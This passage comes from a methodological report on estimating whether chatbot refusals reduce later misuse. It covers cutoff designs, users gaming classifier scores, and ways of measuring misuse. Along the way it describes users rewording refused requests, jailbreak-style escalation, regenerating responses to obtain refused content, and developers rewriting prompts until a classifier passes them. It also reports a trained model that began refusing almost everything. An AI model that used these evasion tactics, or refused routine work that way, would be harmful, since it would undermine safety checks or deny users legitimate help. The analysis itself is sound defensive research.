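The sum over refused conversations compares what users did with what the model predicts they would have done if the chatbot had answered. The sum over answered conversations corrects that prediction, giving the most weight to prompts that the chatbot was likely to refuse.

Thirteen of the 19 combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. The table shows the change in the share of users who continued, with 95% intervals in brackets.

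| Model | Source of conversations | Effect of a refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky prompts | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general traffic | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
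| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky prompts | −4.9 (−11.5 to 1.8) |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 (−6.4 to 0.2) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky prompts | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general traffic | −1.0 (−2.4 to 0.4) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky prompts | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 (−1.2 to 1.8) |
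| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky prompts | +8.2 (−5.9 to 22.2) |

In seven cases, a refusal made users significantly less likely to continue. The raw gap between refused and answered users was often much larger than the adjusted effect. For Koala-13b, adjustment cut the gap from 21 points to 3, because people who send prompts that a model tends to refuse are also more likely to leave after an answer. Refusals by the same version of GPT-4o lowered the share of users who continued by 7.6 points on general traffic and by 2.9 on a sample weighted towards risky prompts, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

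#### How many people retried

The 13 estimates draw on about 22,000 refused conversations, and the user sent another message in about 3,000 of them (14%). Excluding empty messages, 58% of these follow-ups repeated or reworded the refused request, and another 20% escalated with jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 6.5% after an answer. So roughly 9% of refused conversations led to an explicit retry or escalation. In the worked example, 400 of the 1,000 refused users retried, and sorting by last attempt produced a false effect of −9.5 points. With 90 retries, the false effect would have been −1.8 points.

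The true retry rate is probably higher, because people can also start a new conversation. In the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo data, 93% of conversations came from an IP address that appeared more than once. One user sent the same prompt twice in a month, abandoned the conversation in which the model refused, and continued the one in which it answered. Kireyev counts these as one lost user and one retained user, although the same person may have tried again.

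This is like using every attempt in a cutoff study, and it could exaggerate the losses if refusals lead people to open new conversations that go better. To check, Kireyev compared near-identical prompts only when they came from different users. The losses for the two GPT-4 Turbo versions grew. These pairs of prompts were less alike than the original pairs, so the sizes of the losses are not directly comparable, but repeat users do not seem to explain them.

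Retries do seem to explain the one clearly positive estimate, in which refused GPT-3.5 Turbo users appeared 8.2 points more likely to continue. Of the messages these users sent after a refusal, 41% were empty, compared with at most 5.5% for any other model. An empty message made the chatbot generate another response, and in a spot check that response often gave what the chatbot had refused. Comparing only different users reduced the estimate from matched prompts from 7.0 points to 1.9, with an interval from −3.5 to 7.3. Treating each conversation as independent would have made the original 8.2-point estimate look highly significant, with an interval from 6.0 to 10.3. Allowing for repeat users made its standard error more than six times as large.

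#### Limits of the log study

Continuing a conversation is a poor stand-in for misuse. The study counts users as lost whether they drop a harmful plan or take it to another chatbot, and as retained whether they apologise or escalate. It also follows users only as far as the next message, so it can't show what they did later.

The method assumes that the prompt's content and risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's reaction. Wording that influenced the refusal but was left out of the adjustment could bias the result. In six of the 13 cases, the conclusion from at least one comparison of matched prompts would stand unless such a hidden factor more than tripled the odds of refusal. The evidence is weaker in the other cases, sometimes because few matched pairs differed in outcome. Strict models are also hard to study this way. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of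 its risky prompts, with little random variation in which ones it refused, and the interval for its estimate was 23 points wide.

The refusals in these logs came from the models themselves. A classifier that scores only the prompt gives the same text nearly the same score every time, so its blocks lack the chance variation that Kireyev's method requires. A company could therefore use a score cutoff to study the classifier's blocks and chance variation to study the model's own refusals.

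The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, and both websites attracted enthusiasts and testers, who may retry more than ordinary customers. The models mostly predate the safe completions that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.

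## Threshold gaming: who can move a score, and how precisely

Using each user's first attempt prevents an earlier refusal from changing the score, but a user who expects a refusal may still phrase that first request more mildly to stay below the cutoff. If many people with bad intentions do this well, there will be more of them just below 0.80 than just above it, and refusals will look more effective than they are. Economists call this kind of gaming "manipulation of the running variable." The size of this bias depends mostly on how precisely people can control their scores.

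### Influence without precise control

People can influence their scores a great deal without spoiling the comparison, as Lee showed in *Randomized experiments from non-random selection in U.S. House elections* (2008). Lee treats a score as the sum of two parts:

V = Z + e

Z is the predictable part of the score, which depends on a person's characteristics and choices, and e is chance. A student can raise Z by studying, but e depends on which questions come up in the exam. A chatbot user can lower Z by wording a request carefully, and e arises mostly because the user can't predict how a particular wording will score.

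The comparison works if each person is as likely to land just above the cutoff as just below it. Write w for a type of person, g(w) for that type's share of the population, f(v | w) for the density of its scores at v, and f(v) for the density of all scores there. Bayes' rule then gives the mix of types at each score:

g(w | v) = f(v | w) × g(w) / f(v)

If f(v | w) does not jump at the cutoff for any type, the mix of types cannot jump there either.

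Suppose the invented deployment has 10,000 practised users and 10,000 beginners. A practised user has a 3% chance of scoring between 0.79 and 0.80 and the same chance of scoring between 0.80 and 0.81. For a beginner, each chance is 2%. Each range then has about 300 practised users and 200 beginners, so practised users are more common near the 0.80 cutoff than elsewhere, but equally common on both sides of it. If practised users could see their scores and adjust them exactly, all 600 might end up just below 0.80, leaving only beginners just above. Lee and Lemieux (2009), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, compare the case without exact control to a coin flip and warn that exact control can invalidate the design.

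In Lee's study of US House elections, candidates influence their share of the vote but cannot fix the final count in a close race. Suppose one party could throw out its opponent's ballots after learning that it had narrowly lost. It would win nearly all the closest races, and narrow winners would no longer resemble narrow losers. If the party could interfere only until officials had counted 90% of the ballots, the remaining 10% would still leave close races to chance. Similarly, a comparison of chatbot prompts scoring just above and just below the cutoff can remain valid as long as some uncertainty about the score remains after the user's last change to the prompt.

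### What users can do

In *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, McCrary (2007) expects gaming when people know the rule, want a particular outcome and have time to adjust. Chatbot users generally want an answer, but a chat app shows them neither the score nor the cutoff. Before a first attempt, they have only what they have learned from earlier episodes and from other people. They can make a request sound milder, but they would need luck to score in a narrow range just below 0.80.

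Most users have no reason to aim for a score just below the cutoff, since a prompt that scores 0.40 gets an answer just as one that scores 0.79 does. The exception is a user who finds that a milder request gets a less useful answer. If that user could control the score precisely, they would lower it just enough to pass. Retries make control more precise because each response gives the user some information about where the cutoff lies.

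A company could check for gaming by changing its cutoff without announcing it, then comparing the estimate from the first few days, before users can have adapted, with later estimates. But the invented deployment gets only about 250 first attempts a week within 0.05 of the cutoff, so the standard error for one week would be about 9 points. The check would reveal only very large differences.

#### Rewording after a warning

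Facebook users face a similar choice when an automated system deletes a comment and warns them. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* considers whether people who knew their scores in advance would reword comments until the comments scored below the threshold. It concludes that this is not a credible threat on Facebook, and its density test found no jump in the density of scores at the threshold. This evidence concerns what people do before posting. Because the study kept only one comment per user, it provides little evidence on whether people reworded a comment after a warning and how the new version scored.

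Kireyev found that chatbot users reword refused requests. But the refusals in the chat logs Kireyev studied were not based on a score cutoff, so the logs cannot be used to measure how precisely people can control their scores near one.

An AI company could measure how precisely users control their scores by recording the scores of reworded prompts. If 200 rewordings scored between 0.79 and 0.80 and about 200 scored between 0.80 and 0.81, users would be able to influence their scores, but not very precisely. A split of 350 to 50 would suggest that many users had learned where the cutoff was. That split would not arise just because users stop rewording once they get an answer, since the company would count refused rewordings as well as successful ones.

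### What developers and operators can do

Developers can control scores much more precisely than ordinary users can. Google returns safety scores to developers who use its cloud filters, and anyone who runs a classifier with openly available weights can score text privately before sending it anywhere. A developer may do this for an innocent reason, such as reducing error messages in an app. But if the app rewrites prompts until they pass, hardly any will remain just above the cutoff, and those that do will be the ones it could not get to pass.

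If the developer passes on the user's original text, the company can limit the problem by scoring that text. Otherwise it should analyse traffic from such apps separately. An app's developer may have a great deal of control over the score while its users have none.

The operator, the company that runs the classifier, can break the comparison without touching a score, because it chooses the cutoff. Suppose staff notice a fraud ring whose prompts score about 0.785, and they lower the cutoff to 0.78 to catch it. If 100 of the 1,000 users just above the new cutoff belong to the ring and 90% of those return, later misuse there will be

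(900 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 18%

If the rate just below the cutoff is also 18%, refusals will appear to have no effect. Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020) note in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs* that this kind of bias can arise even when nobody breaks a rule. A company can avoid it by choosing the cutoff before looking at the cases nearby and by recording the reason for every change.

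### Models trained to stay away from the cutoff

When a classifier scores the model's responses, the model can move the score. Companies often train models to produce fewer responses that the classifier would block. Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this pushes responses towards the cutoff, where the classifier makes the most mistakes. They instead trained models to produce responses that the classifier could judge with confidence.

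Write t for the classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe. If the system shows the response, the chance of a harmful mistake is t. If the system blocks it, the chance of having blocked something safe is 1 − t. With a cutoff of 0.5, the chance of a mistake is therefore highest near the cutoff. Ball and Haupt's training reward is

R = u + t if t ≥ 0.5

R = u − t if t < 0.5

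where u is a separate model's rating of how useful the response is. A response scored 0.45 can earn more by becoming clearly safe or by becoming clearly unsafe, in which case the filter should catch it. The formula does not treat the two directions equally. If usefulness stays the same, moving from 0.45 to 0.05 adds 0.40 to the reward, while moving to 0.95 adds 1.40.

Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, of which 4,000 were attempts to bypass safety training, 3,000 were ordinary instructions and 880 were harmful questions. The classifier was Llama Guard 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They then tested each model on 1,000 new prompts with the filter running, and GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3.

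| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models, and the one drop in helpfulness was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, Ball and Haupt left out the usefulness rating and rewarded clearly safe and clearly unsafe responses equally. The three larger models did about as well as before, but the smallest began refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness fell to 1.40. A third version rewarded models for making their answers to unsafe prompts more blatantly unsafe, so that the filter would catch them. Helpfulness fell for every model, and harmfulness rose for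 three of the four because the filter still missed some answers.

Ball and Haupt did not report how many responses still scored near 0.5. If the training works as intended, a cutoff study will have fewer cases to use. Losing three quarters of the cases near the cutoff would lengthen data collection from eight months to 32. The remaining cases would also be unusual, because they would come from requests where training had failed to move the response's score clearly to one side of the cutoff.

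If few cases fall just above or just below the cutoff, the estimate is less precise but not necessarily biased. Bias arises if the model learns to move scores in different directions for different kinds of request. For example, it might answer borderline chemistry homework in clearly safe ways and borderline questions about poisons in clearly unsafe ones. Few cases would then remain near the cutoff, and those just below might come from different people than those just above. Training a model only to avoid the filter can instead leave a surplus of responses just below the cutoff. The invented deployment avoids both problems by scoring the prompt before the model responds.

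### Density tests

McCrary uses a hypothetical drug trial to explain why a jump in the number of cases at the cutoff suggests gaming. A doctor randomly sends patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give the drug only to those in room A. If the patients find out, room A will become crowded. In the invented deployment, the scores of users who game the classifier would cluster just below 0.80.

McCrary's test starts with a histogram of the scores in very narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff. It then fits a weighted straight line to the heights of the bins on each side. The two lines give the estimated density just above the cutoff, f₊, and just below it, f₋. The size of the jump is

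θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

With 1,200 cases just below the cutoff for every 1,000 just above, θ is −0.18. If N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of cases within the bandwidth on each side, and these are spread fairly evenly, McCrary's formula for the standard error becomes roughly

√(4.8 × (1/N₊ + 1/N₋))

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, avoid the histogram. They start from the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of cases at or below each score. This curve climbs steeply where there are many cases, so its slope is the density. They fit a smooth curve to it on each side, usually a quadratic, and compare the slopes at the cutoff:

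T = (f̂₊ − f̂₋) / √(V̂₊ + V̂₋)

The V̂ terms are the squared standard errors of the two estimates, and a T beyond ±1.96 indicates a jump at the 5% level. The analyst chooses only a bandwidth, whereas McCrary's test also requires a bin width.

Another test counts the cases in a narrow strip on each side of the cutoff and checks whether a fair coin could easily have produced the split. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* gives an example with 53 of 100 cases on one side, which could easily happen by chance. Counting suits small samples, but the strip has to be very narrow because higher safety scores may be rarer, and a wide strip would then contain more cases below the cutoff even without gaming.

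McCrary applied the density test to two kinds of vote in the US House of Representatives. In popular elections from 1900 to 1990, there were about as many narrow Democratic wins as the number of narrow losses would predict, but roll-call votes on bills showed strong evidence of manipulation. Representatives can bargain with one another before a vote, and because each vote is public, they can check whether colleagues kept their promises.

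#### Sorting in both directions

A density test can miss gaming when people move their scores in opposite directions. In McCrary's example, teachers know which students would benefit from summer school, so they lower the marks of some who narrowly passed and would benefit, and raise the marks of some who narrowly failed and would not. If the two groups are the same size, the number of students on each side of the cutoff doesn't change, but summer school looks more effective than it is.

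Something similar could happen with a chatbot. Attackers want to stay below the cutoff, while developers who are checking how their app handles a refusal want to go above it. Suppose each side would normally have 100 attackers, 100 of these developers and 800 other users. If 60% of the attackers, none of the developers and 15% of the others misuse the system later, the rate is 18% on each side. Suppose also that refusals have no effect. If all 200 attackers move just below the cutoff and all 200 developers move just above it, the rates become

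(200 × 0.60 + 800 × 0.15) / 1,000 = 24% just below

(200 × 0 + 800 × 0.15) / 1,000 = 12% just above

Refusals would seem to reduce misuse by 12 points, and a density test would find 1,000 users on each side.

House elections may be a real case of sorting that leaves the counts unchanged. Political scientists have since found that incumbents had a systematic advantage in very close postwar House races. Because some were Democrats and others Republicans, these advantages could largely cancel out in a count of narrow Democratic wins and losses. Checking earlier behaviour, as in the placebo checks described above, can reveal this kind of sorting.

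The same cancellation can occur when a system refuses a prompt if either of two classifiers flags it. There may be too many cases just below the cybersecurity cutoff and too few just below the biology cutoff, and these offset each other if the analyst reduces both scores to one distance from the boundary. *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) addresses this by reversing the sign of the distance wherever the jump is negative, so that the jumps add together. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) checks whether, along every stretch of the boundary, about half of the nearest cases are on each side.

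#### Too few cases to detect a jump

With one month of data from the invented deployment, θ has a standard error of about 0.14. A 20% surplus just below the cutoff would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the test would not detect it. After eight months, the standard error would be about 0.05, and the test would almost certainly detect a surplus of that size. *Kernel Choice Matters for Local Polynomial Density Estimators at Boundaries* (2023) adds that gaming can make the estimated jump less precise.

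Gerard and colleagues criticise the usual practice of assuming there was no gaming if the test finds no jump, and abandoning the cutoff if it finds one. The test may miss serious gaming in a small study and detect gaming too slight to matter in a large one.

#### Bunching from retries and other causes

Retries can produce a jump in density at the cutoff even when no one games their first attempt. In the last-attempt example, a density test on users' final scores would show a large jump, although their first attempts were evenly split. The analyst should therefore test the same score that the estimate uses.

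Other bunching is unrelated to people's choices. Gerard and colleagues studied a benefit rule based on the number of months between two layoffs. Layoffs bunched at the cutoff partly because February has only 28 days, so they excluded workers whose earlier layoff fell after the 28th of a month. Safety scores can bunch in a similar way because some prompts are popular or because a block stops a response partway through.

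### Dropping the cases nearest the cutoff

If people gaming the classifier end up just below 0.80, the analyst can leave out every case between 0.79 and 0.81 and extend the fitted lines across the gap. Economists call this a doughnut-hole design. The estimate becomes less precise because it leaves out the cases closest to the cutoff. With evenly spread scores, a uniform kernel and a bandwidth of 0.05, the standard error in the invented deployment rises from 1.5 to about 2.3 points.

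Dropping the cases nearest the cutoff may also fail to remove the bias. Suppose there would normally be 100 practised users and 1,000 others near the cutoff on each side, but all the practised users above it reword their prompts to land just below, leaving 1,200 users just below and 1,000 just above. Dropping the nearest cases removes the practised users who moved, but one user in eleven further below the cutoff is still practised, compared with none further above.

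If half the practised users misuse the system later, the 18% rate just below the cutoff implies a rate of 11.6% among the others there. With a rate of 10% above the cutoff, refusals lower misuse among these other users by 1.6 points. If we ignore any slope, the doughnut-hole design compares 10% with

(1,000 × 0.116 + 100 × 0.50) / 1,100 = 15.1%

and reports a fall of 5.1 points. That is closer to the truth than the original 8 points but still three times too large.

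Gerard and colleagues object that the doughnut-hole design estimates an effect for a hypothetical population, the people who would be at the cutoff if nobody could game it. Extending the regression lines to that population requires strong assumptions about how gaming works.

### Bounds that allow for gaming

Gerard and colleagues instead calculate the range of effects consistent with the amount of gaming in the data. They assume that gamers are always on one side of the cutoff and that everyone else's scores have a smooth density at the cutoff. Their examples involve benefits that people want, so their gamers are above the cutoff, whereas people trying to avoid a refusal would be below it.

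In the invented deployment, suppose there are 1,200 cases just below 0.80 and 1,000 just above. The gamers' share of those just below is then

1 − 1,000 / 1,200 = 1/6

so 200 of the 1,200 are gamers. These include practised users whose prompts would have scored below the cutoff anyway. The log does not identify them, but it shows that 18% of the 1,200 users, or 216 people, misused the system later. The effect on non-gamers depends on how many of those 216 were gamers.

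| Gamers who misuse the system later | Non-gamers who do so just below the cutoff | Effect of a refusal on non-gamers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 216 of 1,000 (21.6%) | −11.6 points |
| 36 of 200 | 180 of 1,000 (18.0%) | −8.0 points |
| 100 of 200 | 116 of 1,000 (11.6%) | −1.6 points |
| 116 of 200 | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 0 |
| 200 of 200 | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | +8.4 points |

The estimate of −8 points widens to a range from −11.6 to +8.4, before allowing for sampling error. If gamers are at least as likely as other users to misuse the system later, which seems plausible, the range runs from −8 to +8.4, and the ordinary estimate is the most favourable result possible. Refusals still reduce misuse among non-gamers unless at least 58% of gamers misuse the system later, so evidence about that rate would be very useful.

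Information from before the first attempt can narrow the range. Suppose there are 900 users without previous violations on each side of the cutoff, and 300 users with previous violations below it but only 100 above. Suppose also that all the surplus below the cutoff comes from gaming by users with violations, so the 900 without violations include no gamers. If 108 users in each group below the cutoff later misuse the system, the rate among those 900 is known, but the 100 non-gamers with violations could include anywhere from 0 to 100 later misusers. The rate among all 1,000 non-gamers below the cutoff is then between 10.8% and 20.8%, and the effect is between −10.8 and −0.8 points, a range that excludes zero.

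Gerard and colleagues also suggest reporting a breakdown point, the largest share of gamers at which the conclusion still holds. Ignoring sampling error, the invented deployment's breakdown point is about 9% of the users just below the cutoff, or roughly 1,098 cases below for every 1,000 above. McCrary's test would miss a surplus of that size about half the time, even with eight months of data. So a density test that finds no jump is weak reassurance here, and the company should report the bounds anyway.

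Gerard and colleagues applied the method to unemployment insurance in Brazil, where workers qualified only if at least 16 months had passed since the layoff behind their previous claim. Among 102,791 workers near the cutoff, the density jump implied that 6.4% of those just above it were gamers. Without accounting for gaming, they estimated that eligibility added 29.4 days without a formal job during the first six months. The bounds that allowed for gaming were 26.4 and 38.7 days. Over two years, the estimate was 61.9 days and the bounds were much wider, at 31.4 and 80.9 days, because some workers stayed out of formal work for a very long time. The effect on the median worker had narrower bounds of 75 and 98 days.

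An AI company would face the same problem if it counted every later misuse request, since a few automated accounts might send thousands. The estimate could change completely depending on whether those accounts had gamed their scores. Capping the count for each user, or recording only whether a user returned, would limit these accounts' influence.

If the model doesn't always follow the cutoff, some gamers just below it may be refused anyway, so the split of gamers between refused and answered users is also unknown. The method considers every split that fits the data and keeps the most extreme results. A company can avoid this step by bounding the effect of crossing the cutoff instead, as Gerard and colleagues did for eligibility in Brazil.

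For scores with only a few levels, *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) estimates what the distribution would have been without gaming and uses that estimate to derive bounds. It assumes this distribution is log-concave, which rules out more than one peak. A safety score that piles up near both 0 and 1 does not fit that assumption over its whole range.

The bounds of Gerard and colleagues don't cover the effect of refusals on gamers, because a gamer never appears just above the cutoff. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) derives bounds for the average effect on everyone at the cutoff, including gamers. With either method, a company learns least about the people who are best at avoiding refusals, who may be the ones it most wants to stop.

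## Measuring misuse after the refusal

The estimates so far have taken for granted that the company can tell who misuses its chatbot later. In practice it has a log of requests and some way of marking the harmful ones. It therefore measures the share of users who stay on the service, attempt something harmful and get caught:

measured misuse = P(stay) × P(attempt | stay) × P(detection | attempt)

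Suppose 90% of answered users keep using the chatbot, 25% of them attempt misuse, and the company detects 80% of those who do. The measured rate is then the familiar 18%. A refusal could lower it to 10% in at least three ways:

| What the refusal changes | Users who stay | Stayers who attempt misuse | Misusers the company detects | Measured misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (users just below the cutoff) | 90% | 25% | 80% | 18% |
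| Fewer harmful attempts | 90% | 13.9% | 80% | 10% |
| Fewer detected attempts | 90% | 25% | 44.4% | 10% |
| More departures | 50% | 25% | 80% | 10% |

If more users leave, the log does not show whether they gave up or took their requests to another service. If they all continued elsewhere at the same rate, the refusal would have moved misuse without reducing it.

The company should define the outcome before looking at the data. For the 30 days after the episode, it should record whether each user was active, whether they sent another harmful request, and whether the system answered it, since a failed attempt does less damage.

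### When the intervention itself changes the count

An intervention can change measured misuse even if users behave as they would have without it. For example, a flagged request that is still in a Claude conversation can trigger the classifiers again. Suppose 5% of refused users return to the conversation two days later with a harmless question, and the old request triggers another flag. A company that counted flags would find 5 percentage points more misuse above the cutoff, although nobody had attempted any new misuse.

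Fallbacks can produce the opposite error. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that a dual-use biology question can move a conversation from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, which has no such fallback, and leave it there. If the first of a user's five virology questions triggers the switch, that user may set off the stricter biology classifier only once. A user whose first question scores just below the cutoff stays on Opus 5.5, where any of the other four can set it off. The first user can therefore have fewer flags for the same questions.

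Answers also lead to follow-up questions. Suppose refusals don't affect whether people start new harmful projects, and 10% of users on each side of the cutoff do so. Another 8% of answered users come back after the episode to ask about the answer they received, and these questions score high. Refused users have no answer to ask about, so the measured rates are 18% for answered users and 10% for refused users. The whole 8-point difference comes from follow-ups to the original request. These follow-ups may well be harmful, but they do not show that a refusal discourages people from trying something else.

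To limit these errors, the company can judge each later request without the flagged text, apply the same standard whichever model answered, and mark whether the request continues the original task. Counting only requests in new conversations would be simpler, but it would include more of refused users' requests than of other users', because refused users have more reason to start a new conversation.

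### Why the same classifier should not judge the outcome

The classifier's own scores are the easiest way to measure later misuse, but a refusal shows users which wording gets blocked. If they phrase later requests more mildly, the classifier will miss more of them, and detection could fall from 80% to 44.4%, as in the table. The company would then detect less misuse even though just as many people were attempting it.

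The Facebook study, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, has a version of this problem because it measures later rule-breaking by counting comments that Facebook hid or deleted. People who learned to write hostile comments that passed the filter would appear to have improved. Reports from other users also led to some removals, so the measure did not depend entirely on the classifier.

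Errors that are equally common on both sides of the cutoff do less damage. If the company detects 80% of misusers and wrongly marks 5% of other users, then

measured effect = (0.80 − 0.05) × true effect

and a true fall of 8 points appears as a fall of 6. Kireyev makes a similar point about errors in labelling refusals. If they are unrelated to what users do next, they shrink the estimate but cannot reverse its sign, so the danger comes from errors that are related to it.

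#### Independent labels

A separate model or a human reviewer can label later requests without using the classifier's score. Kireyev used GPT-5.4 mini to label refusals, and WildGuard, an open-weight model, when OpenAI's content filter rejected the text. When both models gave a label, they agreed 89% of the time. In a study of misuse, such filters would probably reject the most dangerous requests most often.

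Measuring rare outcomes requires very accurate labels. If 1% of users misuse the system and the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the others as misusers, about half of those it marks will be innocent. A person should therefore check the cases that an automated labeller marks as harmful.

Reviewers should not know which side of the cutoff a user was on, because they may read an ambiguous request more suspiciously if they know the system refused the user before. The company has to remove the score, the refusal, any notice and the name of the model that answered from what reviewers see.

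Reviewers also need to read some requests that the classifier did not flag. Suppose refused users send 10,000 later requests and the classifier flags 200. Reviewers read all 200 and a random 490 of the other 9,800, and find 150 harmful requests in the first group and 5 in the second. Each of those 5 represents 20 harmful requests, so the estimated total is 250, of which the classifier caught 60%. Repeating this for users who were answered would show whether the refusal changed the share that the classifier catches. The estimate would be rough because the random sample contains only 5 harmful requests.

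Reviewers should see all of a user's later requests together, because a single request can look innocent when the project behind it is not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a weapons group in Yemen that split its work across sessions so that none revealed the full purpose. It also describes a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods whose supplier queries and requests for quotes looked mundane one at a time. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company's investigators also look for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

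Abuse reports from victims, other platforms or the police do not depend on the classifier, and they can reveal harm outside the chatbot. But they often arrive months later, and many victims will not know that the person who harmed them used AI. Even when victims do know, the company may be unable to connect the report to an account.

### Users who leave

A company that cares only about misuse of its own chatbot can count everyone who leaves as not misusing it. But downstream misuse also includes harm done with other tools, and data on that harm are missing for users who leave.

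Comparing only the users who stay can mislead, because the refusal may have influenced who stayed. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) examines this problem in a study of Romanian high schools. Students who miss a school's admission cutoff may be less likely to take the final exam, even if nobody manipulates admission scores. The original result held up for students from selective schools, who all take the exam, but not in towns with only two schools, where missing grades could have changed the conclusion.

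News sites have a related problem because readers can reply only to comments that the site publishes. Bronner and Dimmery, in *A statistical framework for analyzing the effects of content moderation and toxicity*, studied published and rejected comments from one of the largest Swiss news sites. They wanted to know how toxic comments affect later discussion, and how much engagement moderation costs. They estimate controlled direct effects, meaning the effect of one thing while another is held fixed. For toxicity, the target is roughly

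E[Y(toxic, published) − Y(not toxic, published)]

where Y is the later discussion. This describes a world in which the site publishes every comment without checking it first. Bronner and Dimmery use a regression discontinuity for part of the estimate, but the rest depends on adjusting for recorded differences between comments.

The equivalent for a chatbot is the effect a refusal would have if every user stayed. The cutoff makes refused and answered users comparable at their first attempt, but it doesn't make those who remain a month later comparable. To estimate this effect, the company would have to model who leaves, and some reasons for leaving won't be in its records.

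#### Lee's bounds

*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) calculates a range for the effect without modelling who leaves. It studies Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. The government randomly assigned applicants to the programme or a control group, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme changed who had a job. The range is for the effect on people who would have had a job with or without the programme, and it assumes that the programme affected employment in only one direction.

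For the chatbot, the assumption is that a refusal may drive users away but never keeps anyone who would have left after an answer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answered users stay, compared with 855 of 1,000 refused users. The share of answered stayers who would have left after a refusal is

p = (0.900 − 0.855) / 0.900 = 5%

or 45 people. The company cannot identify them, but it knows that 180 of the 900 answered stayers misuse the system later. If all 45 are misusers, removing them leaves 135 misusers among 855 people (15.8%). If none are, it leaves 180 among 855 (21.1%). Among the 855 refused stayers, 100 misuse the system (11.7%). The effect on people who would stay either way is therefore between −9.4 and −4.1 points, before allowing for sampling error.

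The range widens quickly as more people leave. If only 720 refused people had stayed, it would run from −11.1 to +13.9 points. The refused group has 80 fewer misusers, so departures can explain the whole difference only if refusals drove away at least 80 people.

The width of Lee's bounds depends on how much the intervention changes the amount of missing data, rather than on the amount itself. In week 90 of the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people, yet Lee's bounds on the programme's effect on wages were 4.2% and 4.3%. Bounds that fill in missing wages with extreme values can be far wider, and in week 208 they ran from −75% to +80%.

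The assumption that refusals only drive people away is doubtful for chatbots, because a user might leave satisfied after an answer but come back to try again after a refusal. Without this assumption, up to 100 of the refused users who stayed could be people who would have left after an answer. The range in the example then becomes −23.8 to +8.6 points, calculated with a method that Lee credits to Zhang and Rubin.

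Neither range covers people who leave after a refusal. If nothing is known about the 100 answered and 145 refused users who left, the effect on misuse across all services could be anywhere from −18 to +6.5 points, even assuming nobody who stayed also used another service.

### Where refused users go

To narrow that range, researchers need evidence on what people do elsewhere. The largest datasets come from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a website where users choose the better of two models' responses. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. According to Kireyev's summary, refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. Users clearly prefer an answer, but choosing one on a comparison site takes no extra effort, so it does not show that they would switch services to get one.

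*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses LMArena data to estimate a discrete choice model, which infers from people's choices how they weigh response quality against the chance of a refusal. The proprietary models gave better responses than open-source ones but refused more often. In the estimated choice model, this strictness lets weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts, and requiring every company to follow the same moderation policy could shift market share back to the proprietary models. This is evidence of displacement in aggregate, but the study does not track individual users across services after a refusal, so it cannot be used to estimate the share who switch.

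The share of misuse that moves to other services could change the conclusion of a cutoff study. If 5 of the 8 points of misuse that disappear from the invented deployment reappear on other services, refusals reduce total misuse by only 3 points. Harm might still fall by more than this suggests if the other services' models are less capable.

#### Cases from threat reports

AI companies publish reports on the operations they disrupt, and some describe what people did after a refusal or a ban. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the user paused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead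 without ChatGPT's help. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the campaign probably used Chinese models running on local machines.

OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, mostly on posts with no engagement. If the user had not returned with the status report, the log would have ended at the refusal, just as it would for someone who had given up.

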